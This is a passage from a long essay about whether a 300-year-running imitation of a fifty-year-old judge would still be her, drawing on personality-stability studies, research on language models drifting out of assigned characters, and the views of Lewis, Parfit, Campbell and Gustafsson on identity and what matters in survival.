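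Watching the imitation for a few decades might not show whether it has a core that never fades. Suppose one mind has no core and loses half of its remaining original features every 50 years. Another has a core of 30% and loses half of its other remaining original features every 33 years. After 20 years, both have kept 76% of their original features. After 40 years they have kept 57% and 60%, a difference that a rough test could easily miss. After 300 years they have kept 1.6% and 30%.

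An apparent core may also just be fading slowly. If half of Alice's features had a half-life of 10 years and the other half had a half-life of 200 years, the slower half would seem nearly permanent for the first few decades. About 18% of her features would be left after 300 years, but only 1.6% after 1,000.

In the model, each feature fades independently of the others, but real convictions may not. If the imitation stopped believing that people are responsible for their actions, it might give up most of Alice's views about punishment within a week.

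### What people keep over a lifetime

Psychologists have measured how stable personality is over time, though they have not counted how many of a person's features last. They often do this by correlating people's scores on a trait at two times. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores line up perfectly, so that everyone keeps their place relative to the others, and about 0 if early scores don't predict later ones.

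*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared personality questionnaires that 1,795 Americans completed in adolescence and again 50 years later. The average correlation was 0.31 after correcting for measurement error and 0.23 without the correction. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) compared teachers' ratings of 174 Scottish pupils with ratings by the same people and their friends or relatives 63 years later. Simple correlations showed no significant stability, though a more complex analysis that allowed for differences between raters gave 0.26 for stability of moods. Damian and colleagues suspect that the switch from teachers to other raters hid some of the stability. Personality is steadier in adults than in teenagers, so the closest comparison to Alice, who is fifty, may be a group of 99 men described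 by Harris and colleagues. These men took the same test in 1947 and again in 1977, when their average age was 77, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.74 on different scales. Mental ability can be even more stable. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) cites a correlation of 0.67 between intelligence scores at age 11 and at age 70.

These results do not show whether people have a permanent core. In 1984 the psychologist James Conley estimated that the correlation for personality traits, corrected for measurement error, falls by 2% a year. At that rate it would be 0.36 after 50 years and 0.002 after 300. Fraley and Roberts estimated in 2005 that correlations starting in adolescence level off at about 0.20, without a correction for error. The corrected 50-year result of 0.31 is near Conley's 0.36, and the uncorrected result of 0.23 is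 near Fraley and Roberts's 0.20. If both patterns continued for 300 years, Fraley and Roberts's correlation would be about a hundred times Conley's.

Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, found evidence for a large core by combining many studies. They attributed 83% of the reliable differences between people's personality traits to stable influences. But according to Replication Index, if the changeable part disappeared as quickly as their model implies for older people, correlations over 20 years should be as high as correlations over 10. In a study that tested American adults three times over about 20 years, the 20-year correlations were lower for all five main traits. For neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, the two 10-year correlations were 0.78 and 0.80, and the 20-year correlation was 0.72. The same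 data suggest that traits keep more than 99% of their stability each year. At 99% a year, the correlation would fall to about 0.05 after 300 years, but three measurements are too few to show whether the decline would stop before then.

There are other reasons why we cannot use human data to work out how much of Alice would be left. A correlation of 0.31 does not mean that people kept 31% of their features. If everyone became more conscientious by the same amount, the correlation would be 1 even though everyone had changed. The people Damian and colleagues studied did change together to some extent, by half a standard deviation on the average trait, generally towards maturity. Their personalities also grew closer to the typical pattern.

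The causes of stability may not carry over to an imitation either. Damian and colleagues suggest that personality may last partly because genes keep influencing it and partly because people seek out similar roles and surroundings throughout their lives. Alice may have stayed patient for decades because every morning she went to a courtroom where people expected her to be patient. An imitation doesn't go to a courtroom, and engineers might copy her patience without copying what maintained it.

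### Memories, skills, character and values

A single percentage also combines things that may fade at very different rates. Alice remembers her first trial, can tell when a witness is evading a question, is patient, and believes that a poor defendant deserves as careful a hearing as a rich one. Suppose her memories, skills, character and values each make up a quarter of her features. An imitation that kept all of her memories and skills but none of her character or values would score 50%. So would one that kept only her character and values.

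Alice's skill at questioning witnesses would probably fade, because the imitation will have no witnesses to practice on for 300 years. Its values could also change, because its job is to examine them, and there would be little point in running a reflection that could never change any of Alice's convictions. If the imitation lost half its remaining memories every 25 years and half its remaining original values every 200, then after 300 years it would keep about one memory in 4,000 but 35% of her values.

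*Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene, 2017) describes how memory and character could separate. Greene is answering the philosopher Bernard Williams, who discussed a 342-year-old woman in a Karel Čapek play who has lost interest in life. Williams thought this would happen to anyone who lived long enough, because someone with a fixed character wants only a limited range of experiences and will eventually have had them all.

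Greene replies that repetition is boring only to someone who remembers it. A person who has forgotten their last visit to a restaurant can order the same dish and enjoy it as though it were new. Memory as limited as ours could therefore keep a very long life interesting, and the person living it could have the same character throughout while forgetting nearly everything that had happened. Greene also thinks that future technology could treat boredom directly, much as drugs treat depression, without making the patient someone else. He argues that such lives are possible but does not estimate how often character would last.

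His reply also suggests a danger for an imitation that forgets nothing. If Williams is right about repetition, perfect memory would remove the protection that fading gives. The imitation might grow tired of questions that Alice cared about deeply, and its character could change as a result.

### Records that outlast convictions

Computers make such a memory possible. Suppose the imitation thinks in words, at 150 words a minute for 16 hours of each subjective day. It would produce 144,000 words a day and nearly 16 billion in 300 years, which would fit on an ordinary laptop as plain text. In year 280 it could look up exactly what it thought about a case on a particular afternoon in year 3, which no human could do.

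A complete log wouldn't stop the imitation's values from changing, though. The imitation would have to decide which entries to look up, and it would judge them by the values it had by then. A woman who finds her teenage diary may learn exactly what she felt at sixteen and think it ridiculous. Similarly, a late stage of the imitation could recall every reason Alice gave for showing mercy to a young offender and find none of them convincing.

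Limited working memory could have the opposite effect. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A window of a million tokens, or word fragments, holds about 750,000 words, which is roughly five days of the imitation's thinking. If a learned imitation kept no other record, it would forget everything older than that. But if engineers had trained Alice's values into the model and then stopped changing it, those values could keep influencing its answers for 300 years. Her character would be less secure if it came only from a written instruction at the start of the conversation.

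### Language models that lose their character

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to characters assigned in this way. They told seven language models to play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the office manager Michael Scott. The conversations ran for over 100 rounds, each a user's message and the model's reply. In some, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In others, the user mostly made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

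Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored the replies for knowledge of the character's background, for style, and for staying in character. They asked the model the same test questions from ten starting points, ranging from an empty conversation to the full one, to compare its early and late answers. Another language model did most of the scoring. One of the researchers rated 250 of the same items by hand, and the two sets of ratings agreed fairly well overall.

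In the conversations full of ordinary requests, the characters had faded significantly by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, the drop became significant only in the final rounds. The longest conversation took up about 110,000 tokens in a model that could hold 262,000, so the models had not run out of context. Larger models lost less of their characters, but the largest still lost a significant amount.

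As the characters faded, the models went back to behaving as they did with no character assigned, rather than becoming erratic. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that by the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the characters' answers from the model's ordinary ones. Sometimes this was an improvement. One model playing Lestat at first gave a suggestive answer to a question about killing someone painfully, but after 102 rounds it refused to help.

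One suspected cause is that the instruction makes up a shrinking share of the text. A 200-word instruction is 20% of a 1,000-word conversation but only 0.25% of an 80,000-word one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes this explanation, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 after finding significant drift within eight rounds. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) says their experiment had a model talk to itself, and discusses another possibility, that a model with no human in the conversation may settle into the kind of behaviour its training reinforced most. Alice's imitation would spend most of its 300 years without human company.

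The subject of the conversation matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three models to measure how far they moved from their usual helpful-assistant character. The study used 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of subject, with another model playing the user. The models moved only slightly when they discussed coding or writing, but much further when the user talked through emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI and self-awareness. An imitation that spends centuries on philosophy may well turn to questions about its own nature.

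Training a character into the model seems to keep it steadier. *Point of Order* (2025) compares simulated speakers in long deliberations, some created by instructions alone and others by further training. In one test, a classifier tried to identify which speaker had produced a given turn. Its accuracy changed between the early and late parts of a simulation by an average of 0.128 for the speakers created by instructions and 0.080 for the trained ones. Training gave steadier results in 12 of 18 comparisons. The trained speakers often became easier to recognise as the simulation went on, so drift need not lead back towards the default.

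These results are most relevant to a learned imitation of Alice that relies on a written description of her. If it behaved like the models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested, its permanent core would be the language model's ordinary behaviour, with nothing of Alice in it. People who checked on the imitation by interviewing it about her life might also think that more of her was left than its work would suggest, because those models stayed in character longer in interviews than in practical tasks.

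The comparison has limits. The fictional characters were each described in a paragraph, so they were much less detailed than a copy built from a real person's letters and interviews. At 144,000 words a day, the imitation would also think through as much text as the longest conversation in little more than half a day, and 300 years is roughly 190,000 times as long. The models didn't lose the characters for good either, since an engineer could restore a character by starting a new conversation with the same instruction.

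Unlike a role-playing language model, an emulation of Alice would have no helpful assistant underneath to return to, unless its builders put one there. How it changed would depend on the workings copied from her brain and on what happened to it, so experiments on role-playing models give little idea of how quickly it would change.

### Two ways for a copy to grow apart

Even a perfect copy would soon differ from the living Alice. Brunet distinguishes two possible reasons, which lead to different conclusions about whether anything has gone wrong.

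The first is that the copy and the original have different experiences. Suppose Alice goes home after the scan and spends a year looking after her sister, while the imitation spends a year on moral philosophy. They will come to care about different things and disagree about some cases. Brunet calls this divergence innocent and compares the copy and the original to identical twins. Alice would also have turned out differently if her sister had stayed well, and nobody would call that a defect.

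He therefore thinks a good copy should have the same chance as Alice of responding in each possible way, given the same history and situation, but should not have to follow her actual path. Similarly, people who know the local climate can say how likely rain is on a particular day next year, though nobody can forecast whether it will rain. The copy should change as Alice would have changed if she had lived through the same things.

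How much of the original would be left depends on how a person changes in response to experience, which tests on the first day may miss. An otherwise accurate imitation of Alice could give the same answers as her in the first week, yet abandon a conviction after one clever argument when she might need years. If Alice's features halved every 50 years and the imitation's every 25, then after 300 years she would have kept 1.6% of them and the imitation 0.02%. Brunet suggests comparing a copy's changes with the original's over the same period. Researchers could do this for months or perhaps decades, but not for centuries.

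The second reason is a conjecture. Alice had to live with her bad rulings, and she lost friends over some of her good ones. If her imitation makes a mistake, its operators may be able to restore the previous day's version and carry on as if nothing had happened. Brunet suspects that a system in this position would not keep developing the caution and commitment of someone who has to bear the consequences of their actions. Over a long time, it would become a different kind of agent, rather than Alice with a different history. He thinks even a judge who had never met her might notice the difference.

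The conjecture assumes that the copy knows something about whether its operators can restore it, and acts differently because of that knowledge. It also assumes that the copy has goals or commitments that events can damage permanently, that judges can question it over a long period, and that nobody has an easy way to fake the signs of having something to lose. Brunet presented an earlier version of the idea as a theorem, but now says he has not proved it. To his knowledge, no published study has had judges talk to a copy for weeks or months to see when they notice a difference.

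He proposes an experiment that would separately vary whether the copy believes its operators can reset it and whether they actually do. He expects caution and commitment to depend on what the copy believes and on what it has to lose. A backup that the copy didn't know about and nobody used would make no difference. If the conjecture is right, telling Alice's imitation about the backups that protect it could weaken the caution people chose her for.

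It is less clear that this would make the imitation a worse judge. Many courts give judges secure jobs and protect them from lawsuits over their rulings, so that they can decide cases without fear for themselves. An imitation with nothing to lose might become careless, or it might find it easier to give an unpopular answer.

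## Is a late stage that shares little with the original still the same person?

If Alice has no permanent core, about 25% of her features remain after 100 years in the simple model, and about 1.6% after 300. Philosophers who accept those figures can still disagree about whether the thinker at year 300 is Alice, because they disagree about what makes up a person. To judge the effect of fading alone, suppose the imitation is an emulation, the scan destroyed Alice's brain, engineers run only one copy, and this copy was Alice on its first day.

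### Methuselah

The American philosopher David Lewis's 1976 essay "Survival and Identity" discusses Methuselah, who lives for 969 years, as in the Bible, while new memories and opinions keep crowding out his old ones. Lewis thinks people with ordinary lifespans exaggerate when they say "in later life I will be a different person". He wanted his theory to make the remark literally true of Methuselah after about a century and a half. Parfit's reply, *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), quotes Lewis's statement of this aim.

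Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, defines a person as a set of person-stages. A stage is a physical object that can talk, walk, think and have beliefs, as a person can, but it begins and ends abruptly and doesn't last long. Stages are parts of a person much as legs are parts of a table. Every stage in the set must stand in Relation R to every other, and the set must include every stage that stands in Relation R to all its members. The second condition prevents Alice's forties from counting as a separate person.

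Lewis compares a person to a train, which is the longest available series of coupled cars. The first and last cars of a freight train never touch, but a chain of couplings puts them in the same train. If persons worked this way, every stage of the imitation would belong to one person, since each day is strongly connected to the next. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Lewis also requires the first and last stages of a person to be R-related to each other, not just to their neighbours.

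Memory and character fade gradually, but Lewis simplifies by supposing that two of Methuselah's stages are R-related if they are no more than 137 years apart. Any 137-year stretch of his life is then a person. A longer stretch isn't, because its ends are too far apart, and a shorter one isn't, because it could be extended within the limit. The stretch can begin at any time in the first 832 years of his 969-year life, so if each stage lasts a day, his life contains about 304,000 overlapping persons.

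If the persons in Methuselah's life overlap, any two R-related stages belong to at least one person together, and stages more than 137 years apart never do. Dividing the life into seven successive persons would be tidier, but Methuselah could then go to bed as one person and get up as another, with his memories and plans intact.

Alice's fifty years and her imitation's 300 make a single line of 350 years. With the same cut-off, this line contains about 77,800 persons, of whom about 18,300 include the day of the scan. All of those 18,300 also include the stage at year 1, about 13,500 (74%) include the stage at year 100, and none reaches year 300. The only person who includes the last day begins at year 163, so on Lewis's view the report would come from someone who did not exist until 163 years after the scan.

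### Whose survival?

Lewis wanted to reconcile the claim that identity is what matters in survival with the claim that Relation R is what matters. On his theory the two seem compatible, because two stages are R-related exactly when some person includes them both. Parfit replied that this isn't enough, because that person may be the wrong one.

Of the people who share the scan day, one begins at Alice's birth and ends 137 years later, at year 87. Another begins on the scan day and ends at year 137. The stage at year 100 is close enough to the scan day to be R-related to it. If Relation R is what matters in survival, then on the scan day the first person has what matters, because of the stage at year 100. Yet that person ended thirteen years before that stage. Parfit made this objection using someone who divides in two, which is easier to discuss, though he thought the case of Methuselah more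 important.

In his 1983 answer, Lewis points out that the shared stage does the thinking for both people, so it can't want one of them to survive without wanting the same for the other. The most ordinary wish it can have is the plural wish "let at least one of us survive", and that wish comes true. He illustrates it with an insurance policy from a Justin Leiber novel. The company records your mind from time to time and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Anyone who would be fairly content with this policy already has the plural wish.

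Lewis admits that the wish "let at least one of us survive" is not perfectly commonsensical, and it wouldn't help Alice for long. Nobody who shares her scan day survives beyond year 137, so even this wish would be unfulfilled at year 300.

On his theory, how many people there are now also depends on later events. If the engineers stopped the imitation at year 87, the whole line would last 137 years and contain one person. If they let it run to year 300, about 18,300 people would already have been present on the day of the scan, though nothing about that day would be different. Parfit objects to this feature in the case of division, comparing it to the claim that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945.

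### A changed person

Parfit thinks Lewis's remark about Methuselah confuses two meanings of "a different person". It can mean that he has changed, like the repainted billiard ball, or that he is gone and someone else is there. People often say "he's become a different person" in the first sense, and they need not be exaggerating. Parfit agrees with the philosopher John Perry that the second sense requires a break in continuity, and that a loss of connectedness alone would not be enough.

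The imitation loses so little from one subjective day to the next that its continuity never breaks. If continuity without branching is enough for identity, as Parfit's Wide criterion allows, the thinker at year 300 is still Alice, although she has changed almost completely.

Being the same person as the original Alice would mean much less by year 300 than it usually does. According to Parfit, identity is all-or-nothing, while what matters in survival has degrees, even in ordinary lives. Some people care less about their distant future because fewer of their present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it. If told that this future is just as much a part of their lives, they could answer, on Parfit's view, that this is true but irrelevant, because Relation R is what matters and it will be weaker by then. Alice could say the same about year 300 on the day of the scan, with far more reason.

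Parfit had already imagined beings in nearly this situation in *Personal Identity* (1971), as the last of three examples. They have everlasting bodies that slowly change in appearance, while their memories, intentions and traits last only for limited periods. They have a reason to regard themselves as immortal, because their lives never branch or break, but they also have a reason not to, because the word "I" would convey very little. When one of them says "I spent a period doing such and such", the listeners can't assume that the speaker remembers it, had a similar character then, or still has any of the same plans.

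Parfit suggests that these beings use "I" only where connectedness is greatest. They could speak of "one of my past selves" or "one of my future selves" where connections are weaker, and of an "ancestral self" or a "descendant self" where only continuity remains. For a species that multiplies by dividing, he says the first individual would be as distant from a remote descendant as from his own great-great-grandson.

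In these terms, Alice could say "I" about the imitation next week and "one of my later selves" about year 100. The stage at year 300 may be just a descendant self if only 1.6% of her features are left, but it could still be a distant later self if a core of 30% lasts. Parfit says that speakers can draw these lines in different places without making a mistake. He later explained that talking about successive selves is a way of stressing that a change was important, and that these selves are no more a new kind of object than medieval England is.

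### When the question is empty

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit uses a series of imaginary operations to argue that a question about identity may have no answer. He calls the series the Combined Spectrum because it varies physical and psychological connections together. At the near end, the surgeons do nothing to him. In each case after that, they replace a few more of his cells, and the resulting person's mind is a little less like his. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of the film star Greta Garbo from new matter.

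Parfit considers three things someone could believe about these cases:

1. The person who wakes up is always Parfit. But the person at the far end has none of his cells, memories or traits.
2. There is a sharp line somewhere. With a certain number of cells replaced he would wake up, and with a few more someone else would. Nobody could ever discover where the line was, and it is hard to believe that so small a difference could separate life from death.
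3. In the middle cases, "Will it be me?" has no answer beyond a full description of what the surgeons did.

He accepts the third and calls the question empty in those cases. As with the club that started meeting again, we could choose an answer, but we would not be discovering one.

Gustafsson (2021), in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, uses the same operations to argue that identity can't be what matters in survival. Someone facing one of the middle cases seems to have what matters to a limited degree, but identity doesn't come in degrees. He notes that Lewis could avoid this conclusion by letting being a person come in degrees too. That would replace the sudden change at 137 years with a gradual one, but it would also give up the common-sense belief that someone either is or is not the same person.

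Each operation in the spectrum makes all its changes at once, so a middle case may leave too little to link the person who wakes up to the patient. The imitation loses very little on any one day, so on the Psychological Criterion it never becomes a doubtful case and is still the same person at year 300. The spectrum would apply more directly if the engineers edited the imitation overnight. The chain would hold if they changed 5% of its features, but if they changed half, it might be indeterminate whether the chain had broken, because Parfit doesn't think anyone can say exactly how much connectedness is enough.

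The question at year 300 may be empty for another reason. Lewis's theory implies that the late stage and Alice are parts of different people, while Parfit's implies that they are the same person. But Lewis and Parfit could agree about how many of Alice's features remain and how each day led to the next. If they are both Reductionists, neither can say that the other has missed a further fact. They disagree about how to extend the word "person" to a life that nobody has lived. Parfit quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine's warning that words may have no logical force beyond what our past needs have given them, and those needs came from lives of at most about 120 years.

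Ordinary usage slightly favours Parfit. A woman of ninety remembers nothing of being one year old and has none of the same beliefs or plans, yet her family say she was the baby in the photograph. If we talk about the imitation the same way, it is still Alice at year 300. But the family would not consult a baby about running the household, or expect the woman to hold the same opinions at ninety as she did at one.

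### Does it matter that the ties have faded?

Lewis and Parfit both attach great importance to connectedness, but Scott Campbell disagrees. In *Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?* (2001), he defends what he calls the standard version of the psychological theory, on which a future person can be you, and can have what matters in survival for you, without any direct psychological connection to you. The thinker at year 300 could then give Alice everything that ordinary survival gives, even if none of her features remained.

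Campbell argues at length against Lewis. If being the same person requires connectedness, and a body lives long enough for connectedness to end, then the body must belong to a different person later and to many people at once in between. Lewis tries to make this less strange by counting stages instead of persons. Only one stage is thinking at any moment, so in everyday talk we can say that one person is there. Campbell argues that this doesn't save the view and that the view leads to further absurdities.

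Counting stages may not be enough, because persons of different ages can share a single stage. At year 200, Alice's imitation has 250 years of life behind it. With the 137-year cut-off, the persons who share that stage began between 37 and 137 years earlier. If the imitation thinks "I am 250 years old", the thought is false of all of them. If it thinks "I am 90", the thought is true of some and false of others, and no other age would make it true of them all.

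The absurdities count against Lewis's theory of what a person is. They are much weaker evidence that connectedness is unimportant, because Parfit can agree that one person lives through all 300 years and still say that Alice has little reason for special concern about the final stages. A better argument for Campbell's conclusion would be that Alice has reason to care about tomorrow's imitation as she cares about herself, and that tomorrow's stage will have the same reason to care about the next day's. If what matters is transitive, as identity is, her reason extends to year 300. But what matters could be transitive and still weaken at every step, leaving her little reason for concern by then.

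Gustafsson challenges Parfit and Campbell's shared belief that psychological ties can be what matters, whatever physical process carries them. He starts with Parfit's example of a man who takes one of the sleeping pills that erase memories of the last half-hour before sleep. If only memories count as ties and the chain must run forwards in time, nothing connects the man in that half-hour to the man who wakes up. The man in that half-hour should then be as upset to learn what he had swallowed as if it were a fatal poison. Gustafsson finds this very implausible, since losing half an hour's memories is trivial.

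One fix allows the chain to go back in time before it goes forward. The forgotten half-hour is connected to the early evening, which is connected to the next morning. But this fails when a person divides, because a chain would run from one of the resulting people back to the original and then forward to the other. Each would then have reason to care about the other as they care about themselves, even if they lived in different countries and never met.

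Another repair keeps the chain running forwards but counts lasting beliefs and desires as well as memories. The man who took the pill still has his beliefs in the morning, so he counts as surviving. But beliefs also pass between people. Gustafsson imagines that one of the two people publishes a philosophy paper that convinces the other. Under this repair, enough influence of this kind would count as survival, which it plainly isn't. He thinks the psychological account can exclude such ties only by requiring a normal cause, such as the continued existence of the same brain, which would make the account no longer purely psychological.

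The objection applies to any attempt to count what is left of Alice. At year 280, the imitation could read her old arguments for mercy in its log and accept them again, two centuries after abandoning them. A count of shared beliefs would then go up, even though the imitation had regained the belief in much the same way that a law student might acquire it by reading the same pages.

If Gustafsson is right, it is doubtful whether the emulation ever had what matters in survival for Alice, since it never had her brain, and this is as doubtful at year 1 as at year 300. He himself favours a different account, based on an unbroken stream of consciousness in which each experience flows into the next. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss Barry Dainton's suggestion that such a stream might continue if surgeons gradually replaced a brain with digital parts. If Alice were uploaded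 that way, she could still have everything that matters in survival at year 300, even if she no longer held any of the convictions she had at fifty.

Believers in a further fact also think that fading makes no difference to survival. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm considered someone who is about to divide into two people and asks about one of them, "Will I be Lefty?" Parfit quotes his view that the answer must be simply yes or no, even if all our usual criteria break down. On this view, if the imitation was Alice on the first day, she can survive the loss of every memory and opinion. But the Combined Spectrum is a serious problem for this view, because a believer has to accept either that Parfit could wake up as an exact replica of Greta Garbo, or that replacing a few cells can end a life with no detectable sign.

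### Very long human lives

People might one day face the same question without being scanned. Some researchers hope to stop ageing, and Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate how long people would live without it. A thirty-year-old American has about a 0.13% chance of dying within a year. If that risk never rose, life expectancy would be about 770 years, and 27% of people would live at least 1,000 years. The calculation leaves out wars and global catastrophes.

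The bioethicist Walter Glannon argued in 2002 that a greatly extended life would not give people what they hope for, because the links between their earlier and later mental states would become too weak to support personal identity or prudential concern, the special concern that people have for their own future. On his view, a woman of forty who took a life-extending treatment would be providing for a different person who would later have her body.

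Replies to this argument appeal to overlapping memory and gradual change. A chain of memories would still link the woman at 300 to herself at forty, and there would be no day when one person stopped and another began. These replies work well against the claim about identity, if continuity is enough for identity, but less well against the claim about concern. Slow change can alter someone as much as sudden change, and the woman of forty may still ask why she should make sacrifices for someone who will share none of her loves or plans.

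She might answer that she cares about the woman of 120, who will care about the woman of 200, and that having a good future to look forward to is part of what makes life go well at 120. That gives her some reason to care about the distant future, but only an indirect one, similar to the reason parents have to care about great-grandchildren they will never meet.

Gustafsson and Kosonen offer a way to measure how much concern would remain. They ask whether Prudential Longtermism is true, the claim that our effects on some living person's expected well-being depend mainly on what happens more than 100 years from now. The answer depends partly on how much weight people should give to distant stages of their own lives. The weight of a direct tie between two stages is the proportion of the earlier stage's psychology that the later one shares or remembers. For a chain of stages, they find it compelling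 to multiply the weights of its links. If several chains connect two stages, the heaviest one counts.

For Alice, let each link be a year long. If half her remaining features fade every 50 years, each link has a weight of 2^(−1/50), or about 0.986. After *t* years,

weight of concern = 0.986^*t*,

using the unrounded link. This comes to 25% at year 100 and 1.6% at year 300, the same as the share of her features left. Now add up the weights. If every year is equally good, the first century is worth about 54 years at full weight, and the next two centuries together are worth about 17. All the time after year 300, even if the imitation ran for ever, would be worth about one more year. If Campbell is right that connectedness doesn't matter, each of the 300 years could count in full.

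Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that each year-long stage of a simulation would have to keep 99.9999% of the stage before it for the time after the first century to be worth 10,000 times as much as the first century. They doubt that a simulation would keep this much, because prudential concern is directed at the future. Alice has a reason to want the imitation to remember her, but at year 200 the imitation has no such reason to remember Alice. It would benefit from replacing her memories with more useful knowledge.

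Their calculation assumes that people don't keep old memories at a higher rate than new ones. The result would change if Alice had a permanent core, say 30% of her features that never faded. Only the heaviest chain counts, and at year 300 that would be the single direct tie to the scan day, with a weight of 31%. The chain of yearly links would have a weight of only about 5%, because it also counts the loss of features she gained along the way. Since the weight would never fall below 30%, each extra century would add the equivalent of at least 30 years at full weight, and the total would grow without limit. Whether Alice has such a core is unknown, and it affects both how much of her would be left and whether she has reason to care about the very distant future.

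Copying can also make the distant future important. Gustafsson and Kosonen compare one simulation that lives four good years with two that live three good years each. Adding a second simulation with one good year to the first option doesn't seem to make it worse for the person copied. Taking a year from the longer life and giving two to the shorter one then seems to improve it. So two simulations with three years each are better for that person than one with four. If later copies kept copying themselves, their numbers could outweigh the weakness of each one's connection to the original. Alice might then have much to care about at year 300, spread over thousands of thinkers, each of whom shared as little with her as a single one would.

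The table applies these positions to one emulation of Alice that has no permanent core and loses half of her remaining features every 50 years. The table assumes that the emulation was Alice on the first day, except in Gustafsson's row.

| Position | Year 1 | Year 100 | Year 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, with a cut-off of 137 years | Belongs to every person who includes the scan day | Belongs to 74% of them | Belongs to none of them |
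| Parfit on identity | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Parfit on what matters | Nearly all of it is left | Much less is left | Very little is left |
| Campbell | Can be Alice, with what matters | The same | The same, even with no direct ties |
| Gustafsson on what matters | In doubt, because the emulation lacks her brain | Equally in doubt | Equally in doubt |
| Believers in a further fact | Alice | Alice | Alice, however much has changed |
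| Glannon's argument, applied to Alice | Alice | Ties much weaker | Identity and prudential concern both gone |
| Gustafsson and Kosonen, weight of Alice's concern | 98.6% | 25% | 1.6% |

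## Does losing the original's values matter more than losing their memories?

Parfit's definition of connectedness counts connections without ranking them, so a forgotten holiday and an abandoned principle count equally. He comes closer to a ranking when he discusses desert, or whether someone still deserves punishment or reward for what an earlier stage did. He says that a change of character seems more relevant to desert than a loss of memory. This is plausible, since a man who has forgotten a robbery but would happily commit another seems to deserve more blame than one who remembers his and has become honest.

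If something similar is true of trust, two late stages that kept the same share of Alice could deserve very different treatment.

### What people treat as essential

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online studies with American adults to find out which changes make people say that someone is no longer the same person. In the first, 148 participants read about Jim, an accountant who receives new brain tissue after a car accident. In one version he thinks and acts as he did before. In each of the others he loses one thing: the ability to recognise objects, all his desires, all his memories of life before the accident, or his conscience, so that he cannot tell right from wrong and other people's suffering does not move him. Participants rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

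The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when Jim could not recognise objects, and 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires. It rose above the neutral point of 4 only when he had lost his conscience, which averaged 4.8. One participant who read about the memory loss thought it mattered because a man who had forgotten everything he ever learned would end up with a different character.

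Two of the other studies covered many separate traits. In one, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0% (the same person) to 100% (completely different). In the other, 79 people imagined meeting a friend they had last seen forty years earlier, at age 25, and rated how much each change in him altered his "true self".

| Kind of trait | Removed by a pill | Changed in an old friend |
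|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Personality | 51.8% | 45.3% |
| Memory | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Perception | 37.7% | 29.7% |

The old friend is the closest of these cases to Alice's imitation, because he changes slowly and nothing dramatic happens to him.

The averages combine memories with very different ratings. Participants thought losing memories of commuting to work would change someone by 22%, but losing traumatic memories would change them by 66%, more than the average for moral traits. Similarly, Alice's memory of a bad ruling may matter far more than her memory of where she parked that day.

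The remaining two studies used supernatural stories. When 318 people imagined a man's soul moving into a new body, they thought his moral traits were more likely to go with it than his memories. Another 118 people chose which of two traits would survive reincarnation. They chose each of ten moral traits more often than any of ten other traits, which included intelligence and humour. They chose honesty most often, 89% of the time. Participants who did not believe in souls or reincarnation gave much the same answers as those who did.

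Taylor, Kalbach and Rose propose a rival explanation in a poster: these judgments depend directly on whether someone has kept their purpose in life, not on morality. One of their characters is an immoral hacker, whose purpose and morality can change independently. Alice's case would not help decide between the two explanations, because fairness is a large part of a judge's purpose.

### Families who watched the change

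People may judge imaginary patients differently from someone they know. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) therefore surveyed 248 people from online support groups about someone they knew with a degenerative disease, usually a spouse or partner. Seventy-six of the patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and social behaviour. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

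Families rated how far the patient still seemed to be the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Families also said that the three diseases interfered with daily life about equally, so severity does not explain the difference.

Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how well each symptom predicted perceived change in identity, holding the other symptoms constant. On a standardised scale where 0 means no relationship, the figure for moral change was 0.73. Difficulty with language was second at 0.15, and memory loss was at −0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

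The result for memory is less certain than it looks. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28. This was not statistically significant, but with 114 patients the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. The same relatives rated both the moral changes and the change in identity, so a woman who feels that her husband has become a stranger may describe him as less loyal for that reason.

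Relatives judge from the outside, as people waiting for the imitation's report would, but Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memory might matter more to the person losing it. In *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, Molouki and Bartels (2017) asked 292 adults how much they would still feel like themselves after a change in each of 40 personal characteristics, from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). When the question did not say whether the change was good or bad, participants still rated changes in memories as the least disruptive to being themselves, with an average of 26, compared with 31 for experiences, 37 for preferences, 48 for personality and 63 for moral characteristics.

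Part of the reason may be that people expect to forget. In a second study by Molouki and Bartels, 299 participants picked the characteristics they most expected to improve, stay the same or get worse. Of the memories they picked, 76% were ones they expected to get worse. Changes for the worse also disturbed people much less when they were expected, with an average of 39 for characteristics they expected to worsen and 72 for those they expected to stay the same. An imitation that expected to remember everything might be more upset by forgetting than these participants were.

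### Changes for the better

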